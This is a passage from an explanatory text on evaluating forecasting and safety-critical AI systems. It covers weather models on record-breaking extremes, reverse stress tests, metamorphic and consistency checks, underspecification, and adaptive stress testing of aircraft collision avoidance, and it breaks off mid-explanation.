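A buyer can instead wait until the weather breaks records in the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first released as the preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

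Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI forecasts of these events were too mild, and increasingly so the further the weather went past the old record. The researchers concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

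HRES did better even though a small data leak favoured the AI models. Those models started from ERA5, which includes observations from up to nine hours after the forecast begins, while the starting data for HRES includes observations from only up to three hours after.

Critics reasonably object that a model can appear to have a cap because of how it was trained. Developers trained these AI models to minimise average squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast by squared error is 40°C. A model that forecasts this never predicts a record, although the chance of one is 50%, and it is two degrees too low on every record day. Anyone who looks only at record days will see a cap, even though the model is forecasting as it was trained to.

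This explains why the AI forecasts were too mild, but I do not think it fully answers Zhang and colleagues, because it does not explain why HRES had smaller errors.

In the same example, a single physics-based run would end at either 38°C or 42°C. On record days its error would be either zero or 4°C, giving a root mean square error of 2.8°C, compared with 2°C for the forecast of the average. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other runs on more than 80% of records. An ordinary run would be warmer about half the time. The reason may be HRES's finer grid or a general tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high.

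A fairer test uses *ensembles*, sets of about 50 forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue. The table gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, and the improvement in the Brier score three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

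| Ensemble | Records missed by every forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | (reference) |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI ensembles clearly beat the raw ECMWF ensemble. But they miss about as many records as the corrected ECMWF ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's Brier score advantage over that ensemble is smaller, at about 12%. A service that already corrects its forecasts should use the 12% figure.

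The result also depends on which dataset supplies the actual temperatures. Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of ECMWF's forecasts, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and at some hours ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score. Measured against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were ahead again, with 50–52% of station records above all the forecasts in an AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble.

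*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Zhang's deterministic models and found the same sensitivity to the choice of reference data. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in 2020, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when compared with ERA5, but larger errors when compared with ECMWF's starting state. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both comparisons.

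They also tested four AI ensembles on the records of 2022, scoring only the part of each forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three were better, by 16–19%, and the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse. The score includes days when no record fell, so it also penalises false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from those days. On days when a record did fall, its forecasts as a whole were 3% worse than ECMWF's. The improvement is therefore more useful for avoiding needless heat warnings than for catching deadly heatwaves.

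Results for tropical cyclones are mixed, consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model underlying WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble. But it underestimated their strongest winds, which ECMWF's ensemble came closer to predicting.

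So the claim that AI models fail on record-breaking weather is no longer true in general. The evidence against it applies to ensembles, and is strongest for heat and weakest for wind. Single AI forecasts still have trouble. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six of them 10 to 15 days ahead, and they generally caught fewer heat extremes than ECMWF's model. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to struggle similarly, and are now testing some, according to Physics World.

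### Starting from the disaster

If the archive has no event bad enough, a team can start from the bad outcome and work backwards. Banks call this a *reverse stress test*. In *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011), SAMA tells banks to start with an outcome that would make their business plan unviable and look for the scenario or combination of scenarios that could cause it. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) lists insolvency and the loss of a banking licence as possible starting points. In Britain, the PRA, which regulates banks and insurers, requires firms to test their plans "to failure" (*Reverse stress testing*, 2023).

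An ordinary stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if house prices fell by 20%, but whoever chooses that figure may choose one the bank can survive. A reverse test removes that choice, because the bank must make the scenario worse until it would fail and then decide whether that scenario is too plausible to ignore.

The same approach works for the flood system. The team can start from an outcome, such as a main-river town flooding at night without a warning, and work out what could cause it. This might happen if melting snow had already filled the reservoir, a storm stopped over the hills, and the upstream gauge failed. The team can build that scenario from real data, such as the rain from one flood and the snow from another year, and run the system on it. STPA also works backwards from losses, but it produces a list of causes, while a reverse stress test should produce a scenario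 specific enough to run.

Weather researchers can now use a computer to turn a past storm into a hypothetical extreme one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes to the initial weather that would turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Their program measured how far the forecast was from the outcome they wanted, calculated which changes to the starting conditions would bring it closer, made those changes, and repeated. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such a storm is only as believable as the weather model that produced it, and the method doesn't estimate how likely it is.

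### Too few extremes, and no reactions

A large number of records can come from only a few events. Each of Zhang's 162,751 heat records is one grid cell at one hour, and a single heatwave can cover many neighbouring cells for days. Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked only at heat that beat the old record for the place and calendar month by more than twice the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum. This left 28 cases in the whole of 2022, some of which may belong to the same event. The AI ensembles' lead was largest in these cases, at 55–62%, but it would be unwise to rely on that figure with so few cases. Adding more years helps, though the climate, the market or a hospital's practices may have been different in older years.

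Replay is also limited because the new system wasn't in use during past events, so nobody reacted to its forecasts. More data won't remove this limit. The flood team's hazard list already includes one result, which is that a replay counts a warning as a false alarm if staff averted the flood by opening a reservoir gate. A replay also can't show whether the duty officer would have believed the warning or whether residents would have left.

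In finance, institutions' reactions can be the main danger. *Basel releases stress-testing guidance*, a report by Risk.net, notes that the Committee wants banks' scenarios to account for other institutions' decisions. If many banks use similar models and all sell on the same signal, prices may fall further than on any day in the archive, even though each model passed its backtest.

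## Tests that work when the right answer is unknown

A backtest needs a known outcome, and some forecasts don't have one. Nobody can yet check a forecast that a dam will fail by 2040. If a patient gets antibiotics after a sepsis alert, nobody will ever know whether that patient would have become septic without the drugs. A conditional forecast, such as "if the reservoir is full in March, the town will flood", can't be checked in a year when the reservoir isn't full.

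When the right answer is unknown, a tester can still check whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that the river will top the town's wall by 2040 and a 20% chance that it will do so by 2050. Any flood by 2040 is also a flood by 2050, so the tester can tell without waiting for either date that at least one of the figures is wrong. Software engineers call the lack of any way to check a single output the *oracle problem*, and they get round it by testing relations between outputs.

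### Changing the input in a known way

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known, at least roughly, and runs the system on both versions. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024), which applies the method to software that predicts where people will walk, gives the general form. For a program *P* and any two inputs *x* and *y*,

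r_in(*x*, *y*) ⟹ r_out(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way.

Here are three such checks on an invented sepsis model that gives a patient a 22% risk. The tolerances in the second and third come from *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026).

| Change to the record | Rule for the new risk | New risk | Result |
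|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 39°C rewritten as 102.2°F, with the unit label changed to match | The same as before | 61% | Fails |
| Bed number changed | Within 5 percentage points of the old risk | 24% | Passes |
| Lactate raised from 2 to 5 mmol/L | No more than 1 point below the old risk | 17% | Fails |

In the first check, the software has probably ignored the label and read 102.2 as Celsius. The second allows a small difference because a bed number carries no medical information but may be correlated with something that does, such as the ward. The third uses lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so more of it should not make a patient look safer. The tester can judge all three results without knowing whether the patient has sepsis.

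These checks can't replace a test of accuracy. A system that gave every patient a 22% risk would pass all three.

The rule itself can also be wrong. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) calls finding the right relations the main difficulty of the method, because they effectively define what the software should do. The lactate rule, for example, may not hold in a hospital that sends everyone with very high lactate straight to intensive care, because those patients may survive more often than patients with moderately high lactate. A system that predicts deaths under the hospital's present care would then be right to break the rule. The same system would be dangerous if the hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care. The tester therefore needs the statement of intended use to decide which rule applies.

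### Probabilities that must agree

Forecasts of single events, such as elections, have fewer inputs to change, but they can still be tested against the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten of these laws into tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their program takes a question, writes logically related ones, puts each to the forecaster separately, and checks whether the answers are consistent.

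The simplest law is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "the river will flood this year" and 55% to "the river will not flood this year". These probabilities can be treated as prices of 60 and 55 cents for tickets that pay $1 if the statement comes true. An opponent sells the forecaster one ticket of each kind and collects 115 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent hands back $1 and keeps 15 cents whether or not the river floods. Traders call this kind of riskless profit *arbitrage*.

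At fixed prices the opponent could repeat the trade for ever, which makes the profit useless as a measure. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market that adjusts its prices as the opponent trades. Moving the price of a statement from *p* to *q* earns log(*q*/*p*) dollars if the statement comes true and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The size of the violation is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee. For an event with probability *a* and a negation with probability *b*, it works out as

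V = −2 log( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

With *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.55,

V = −2 log( √0.27 + √0.22 ) = −2 log(0.9887) ≈ 0.023

The opponent gets this by moving the flood to 52.6% and its negation to 47.4%, and earns about 2.3 cents in either case. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, and answers of 50% and 60% would score roughly 0.01. The measure is stricter near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057, because a forecast of 1% leaves very little room for error.

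The other laws of probability work the same way. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. If the river has a 50% chance of flooding, and the bridge has a 40% chance of closing if the river floods, the chance of a flood and a closed bridge must be 20%. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of both happening scores about 0.013 and fails the test.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

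Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, using questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the other from news articles. They compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

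| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| One event given another | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The result for conditional probabilities is strong, but it is the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters and would probably be weaker on a new group. Stronger models also tend to do better on all kinds of tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks combined predicted accuracy only a little better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting.

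A system can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks. Across all ten checks, that strategy passes seven. It fails the two that multiply conditional probabilities and one that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B without A". By the arbitrage measure, those three checks also tracked accuracy best on the news questions, and the two conditional-probability checks tracked it best on the other set. This suggests favouring checks that an uninformative answer fails.

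Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate either. The researchers built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then replaced the answers with the consistent prices that the opponent would have chosen. The forecasts became more consistent on negation but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. In the flood example, the program would change 60% to 52.6%, which makes the forecast worse if the true chance is 80%.

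### How good language models are now

The models in that experiment are now outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

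Their accuracy has risen too. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and professional forecasters still beat the AI systems in a separate Metaculus tournament from January to April.

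The comparison with top humans rests mainly on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim for this reason. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

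Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with the half of ForecastBench that uses questions from prediction markets. Entrants receive the current market price along with the question. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. A system could come close to the superforecasters by repeating the price.

The best AI systems appear to be close to the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence is much thinner for forecasts over several years, which the Metaculus Cup doesn't cover, and for conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Consistency checks are most useful for these two kinds of forecast. Paleka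 and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and anyone can run them on a new system now.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Relations between outputs can also distinguish systems with similar accuracy scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on the test set. The data don't determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on small choices, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting weights.

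An epidemic forecast shows how this can happen. In a standard model, infected people *I* pass on a disease at rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infections grows according to

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) × *I*

The early data determine only the difference β − 1/*D*, which is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both versions therefore fit the first weeks equally well. Yet under the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between such versions, but a more precise fit to the early data would not.

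The researchers looked for the same problem in a hospital system that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Using the records of about 700,000 American veterans, they trained 15 versions of it, five for each of three types of neural network, each with different random starting weights. On the ordinary test set, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value across all thresholds, so a buyer would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

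Next they changed the test records in ways that should have little bearing on a patient's kidneys. They shifted the time of every entry by a fixed number of hours, and in a second version they also removed all blood tests except a basic panel. Both the hour and the choice of tests can reveal what a doctor suspects, as orders probably did in the Epic model. Scores fell, and the gaps between the copies widened. Two copies differed only in their random starting weights, but one changed its risk estimates far more than the other. Both sometimes switched between alert and no alert, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

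D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall is legitimate, because kidney function varies during the day and the missing blood tests contained real information. But this can't easily explain why two copies that lost the same information reacted so differently. Fixing the problem may not hurt performance, since a copy trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test.

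A stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is in effect a new system each time a hospital refits it, even if its AUROC stays the same.

### A recent case, with a warning

A pilot study by Wu, E and Chen shows something similar to underspecification, though it doesn't use the term. They trained three types of model to detect heart disease in a public dataset of 303 patients and ran five metamorphic checks on the 61 patients in the test set. The first four checks make changes that should not lower the predicted risk, and the last makes a change that should not affect it. The table gives the share of patients for whom each model broke each rule.

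| Change | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.87) | Random forest (AUROC 0.90) | Neural network (AUROC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Resting blood pressure + 15 mmHg | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol + 30 mg/dl | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression + 1 | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | 87% | 64% | 28% |

With so few patients, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but the differences in some rows are large. The case is weaker than one based on 15 copies from nearly the same process, because these models are of different types.

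The ST depression row is odd because all three models predicted lower risk as ST depression increased, yet still ranked patients well. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood supply. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned the wrong direction, but the labels may instead be reversed. The study gives 54.5% as the share of patients with disease, which is close to the share usually given for *healthy* patients in this dataset. If the labels are reversed, the models were predicting health, and many of the apparent violations are correct behaviour. The AUROC would not reveal the mistake, because swapping the labels in both the training and test data leaves it almost unchanged. When every model fails the same check, there is good reason to inspect the data before retraining.

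The rule in the last row has a different flaw. Sex is a real risk factor for heart disease, so a model that responds to it may be working correctly. The rule would make sense for a field such as the patient's insurance number.

### Choosing the checks that matter

It is easy to invent hundreds of relations, and a complex system will break some of them, so the team should start from its ranked list of hazards. For each hazard, it should ask which changes in the input ought to change the action and which ought not to. It should then count changed actions as well as changed scores. Suppose a town evacuates when the chance of a flood reaches 50%. The forecaster who gave 60% for a flood and 55% for no flood has implied two chances of a flood, 60% and 45%, so the wording of the question decides whether people leave their homes. If the town evacuated at 30%, the same inconsistency would not affect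 the decision. Similarly, if a language model gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next, it matters little unless the difference changes the action.

Wu and colleagues propose that before a rule becomes a test, it should cite a medical guideline and be reviewed by two or three specialists. The team should revise or drop the rule if fewer than 80% agree, and should also check that real records show the direction it predicts. The researchers had not yet done the specialist review or the record check for their own pilot, and these might have caught the problems with sex and ST depression. Changes to a patient's record must be physically possible, so related fields may have to change together. For example, a patient in severe shock with normal blood pressure is not a useful test case.

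Simple range checks should come first. In another part of the pilot, the researchers deliberately reversed the sign of every blood pressure and retrained the models, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.007. The filter for impossible values rejected all 61 patients, so the blood pressure check never ran, yet the researchers present the case as a success for metamorphic testing. A one-line rule that blood pressure can't be negative would have found the error.

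In D'Amour and colleagues' tests of language software, a model's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another, so the team needs at least one check for each serious hazard. If it can retrain the system, it should run the checks on several copies, perhaps five, each trained from different random starting weights. When the copies behave differently, that behaviour depends on the random starting weights, and the team can choose the copy that behaves best or add a constraint. A buyer who can't retrain the system can still repeat the checks after every update.

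For the flood-warning system, a short list of tests would be enough. More rain upstream, with everything else unchanged, must not produce a later warning. Gauge readings in feet must give the same forecast as the same readings in metres. The chance of a flood in the next 12 hours must not exceed the chance in the next 24. Renaming a gauge must not change the forecast. The first test matters most because a system that fails it could leave a town with less than six hours' warning. The team can run this test on thousands of invented storms without waiting for a flood.

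## Searching automatically for failures

The flood-warning system will handle most of the storms its team can invent. An *adversarial search* uses a program to find storms the system won't handle. The program runs the system on one scenario, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next scenario.

### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides such work into three tasks. Here, *x* is everything that happens to the system from outside during a run, such as rainfall and gauge faults, *p*(*x*) is how likely *x* is, and *F* is the set of runs in which the system fails.

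| Task | What the tester wants | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (*falsification*) | Some *x* in *F* | Whether there is something to fix, or a condition to exclude from use |
| Find the most likely failure | The *x* in *F* with the largest *p*(*x*) | What to fix first |
| Estimate the probability of failure | P(*x* is in *F*) | Whether the system meets a release criterion stated as a rate |

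Falsification suits absolute criteria. If the flood system's screen must always show a gauge fault within 15 minutes, a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. But falsification is a poor guide to which failures to work on first, because almost any system will fail in a sufficiently unlucky scenario. For example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Knowing how likely a failure is helps engineers separate cases like that from the ones worth working on.

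A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that a small system never fails, but they don't work for large neural networks. According to the Stanford AI Lab, how confident a tester should be after a search finds no failures is an open problem.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method with four parts.

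1. **A simulator.** It contains the system and a model of its surroundings, and moves forward in steps. The tester defines which outcomes count as failures.
2. **Disturbances.** At each step the search chooses what happens to the system, for example a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. A model built from data or expert knowledge gives the probability of each choice.
3. **A reward.** The search earns more for reaching a failure, and more again for reaching it by a likely path.
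4. **A learning method.** The search repeats the simulation many times and shifts towards choices that earned a high reward.

With *T* steps, the objective is to choose *x*₁, …, *x*_T so as to

maximise *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*_T | *s*_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where *s*_t is the state of the simulation at step *t*. The reward expresses the same aim in a form that a program can add up as it goes. Each step earns log *p*(*x*_t | *s*_t). At the end, a failure earns a bonus *R*, and a run without a failure loses *d*, the distance by which the system avoided one. Logarithms add where probabilities multiply, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total is also the most likely.

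In an invented three-hour run of the flood system, each hour independently brings steady rain (probability 0.80), a cloudburst (0.15) or a frozen gauge (0.05). The warning comes too late in two situations: cloudbursts in all three hours, or a frozen gauge in the second hour and a cloudburst in the third. The bonus is 10, and *d* is the number of minutes to spare.

| Hours 1, 2 and 3 | Probability | Warning | Sum of logs | Bonus or loss | Total |
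|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, frozen, cloudburst | 0.0060 | Late | −5.1 | +10 | 4.9 |
| Cloudburst, cloudburst, cloudburst | 0.0034 | Late | −5.7 | +10 | 4.3 |
| Cloudburst, frozen, cloudburst | 0.0011 | Late | −6.8 | +10 | 3.2 |
| Frozen, frozen, cloudburst | 0.0004 | Late | −7.9 | +10 | 2.1 |
| Steady, cloudburst, cloudburst | 0.0180 | 10 minutes to spare | −4.0 | −10 | −14.0 |
| Steady, steady, steady | 0.5120 | 90 minutes to spare | −0.7 | −90 | −90.7 |

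The best-scoring run is a milder storm with a frozen gauge. It is nearly twice as likely as three cloudbursts, which someone choosing a hard case by hand would probably try. The near miss in the fifth row scores far better than the calm day below it, so the search moves towards storms of that kind before finding any failure. Lee and colleagues say a good measure of distance can greatly speed up the search.

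The table also shows how the tasks differ. Falsification could return any of the first four rows. The most likely failure is the first row, at 0.6%. The probability of failure is the sum of all four, about 1.1%, so a team that fixed only the most likely failure would remove only slightly more than half the risk.

This example has only 27 possible runs, and a program could try them all. With the same three choices over 50 steps there would be about 7 × 10²³. Lee and colleagues therefore use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of choices. Each round starts at the beginning of the scenario, follows branches that it has tried before, adds a new one and finishes the run with random choices. It then uses the total reward to update the average for every branch it followed. At each fork, the program takes the branch with the highest value of

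*Q* + *c* √(log *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the average reward after taking that branch, *N* the number of visits to the fork, *n* the number of times the program has taken the branch, and *c* a constant that the tester sets. The square root is large for branches that have rarely been tried, so the program doesn't settle too early on the first promising path. Other versions use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs the next disturbance.

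The method works without access to the system's internal state. In the aircraft study below, the developers supplied their software as a sealed program, so the search couldn't read that state. The search controlled only the *seed*, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which makes it easier to diagnose.

### Near collisions in the air

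Large aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision 20 to 40 seconds ahead and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The United States and many other countries used TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS. They defined a failure as a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

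The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of American radar data. It controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions. The pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. For each starting position, the search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps. It found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

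Those 18 encounters fell into several overlapping kinds:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb reached an aircraft that was now underneath the other one.
- One aircraft turned or changed height unusually fast, which left little time.
- A pilot first flew against the instruction, during the reaction delay, and obeyed only afterwards.
- One of two aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass.

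Most near collisions had more than one cause. The designers could make ACAS X step in earlier to deal with the sudden manoeuvres, but it would then interrupt many more flights that were in no danger.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same instruction and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases these agreements conflict. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, so the finding was not new, but it is good evidence that the method can find a real design flaw without prior information about it.

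The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found a way to a near collision, with the simulated pilots behaving as badly as they could, so it isn't a failure rate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about six million encounters without such a search and estimated the risk per encounter at 0.017% for a later prototype and 0.022% for TCAS. Lee and colleagues also give each failure a likelihood, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is a probability density, so it can help to rank encounters from the same model, but it isn't the chance that one will happen.

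To test whether the tree search was worth the effort, the paper compared it with plain random sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Random sampling found no near collisions at any time limit tested, while the tree search found more as the limit rose. The tree search clearly did better, but random sampling is a weak baseline. The paper didn't test the other kinds of guided search it discusses, so the result doesn't show that tree search is the best choice.

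### Failures that the baseline avoids

*Differential* adaptive stress testing looks for cases where a new system fails and the old one copes. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing the new system and one the baseline. Conditions stay the same in both until the two systems give different advice. The final reward is

(*R* if the new system fails, otherwise −*d*_new) − (*R* if the baseline fails, otherwise −*d*_base)

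and each step adds the log probabilities from both simulators. The search scores highest when the new system fails, the baseline stays well clear of failure, and both runs are likely.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, aircraft using ACAS X had a near collision that TCAS avoided. When the roles were reversed, the search found 39 runs in which aircraft using TCAS had a near collision that ACAS X avoided. Several runs can share a starting position, and counting starting positions instead of runs gives 10 and 22, a proportionally larger gap.

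The individual cases are more useful than the totals. ACAS X tends to give its instructions later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary ones but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its own instructions. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each instruction took effect only after they had swapped places. Large simulations had put the risk of a near collision 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X, depending on the set of encounters, but designers can't see from such an average where they have made performance worse.

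The comparison is easy to set up for the flood system because the duty officer follows a fixed rule that a program can apply. Every storm the search returns is then one in which the old practice would have given the town its six hours and the new system would not. The team can also look for regressions by comparing a new version with the previous one in the same way.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

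Neither kind of search gives a failure rate, because both deliberately choose bad luck. Plain simulation does give one, but it needs an enormous number of runs when failures are rare. If the true probability is *P*, the relative standard error after *n* runs is

√((1 − *P*) / (*nP*))

Suppose the flood system fails only when a gauge breaks and a cloudburst follows, and these events are independent, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Then *P* is 1 in 10,000, and reducing the standard error to 10% of *P* takes about a million runs.

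*Importance sampling* makes the bad conditions common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of a run under the altered conditions, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure:

estimate of *P* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that fail

Suppose the team simulates a broken gauge in half of the runs and, independently, a cloudburst in half. A quarter of the runs now fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004. In 300 runs the team should see about 75 failures, which gives the correct failure probability of 75 × 0.0004 / 300 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is √(0.75 / (300 × 0.25)) = 10%, the same as for a million ordinary runs.

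The saving is this large only because the team knew exactly what causes the failure. Suppose a radio fault can also stop all warnings, and it too happens once in 10,000 runs. The true risk is then twice as high. If the team leaves the radio's fault rate unchanged, there is a 97% chance that no radio fault appears in its 300 runs. The estimate will then be about half the true risk, and the team will have no sign of the error. If a radio fault appears in a run with a working gauge and no cloudburst, that single run has a weight of about 3.9 and pushes the estimate above 1%.

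The choice of *q* therefore matters a great deal, and it can be automated. The cross-entropy method, one of several that the Stanford AI Lab lists, runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to failure, adjusts *q* to make similar runs more common, and repeats. It can still concentrate on one cause of failure and miss another. A team should first search for different kinds of failure, then make sure that *q* produces all of them.

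### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Adaptive stress testing can return many failures that are not useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. The search returned the 25 failures they had asked for, but in all of them the front car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked into it. The car could not have prevented this, and the last 24 failures added no information to the first.

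To get more variety, they changed the bonus. Instead of a fixed amount, a failure earned more the further its paths lay from those of the failures already on the list. They divided each path into *n* segments, took the centre *c* of each segment, and averaged the distances between corresponding centres:

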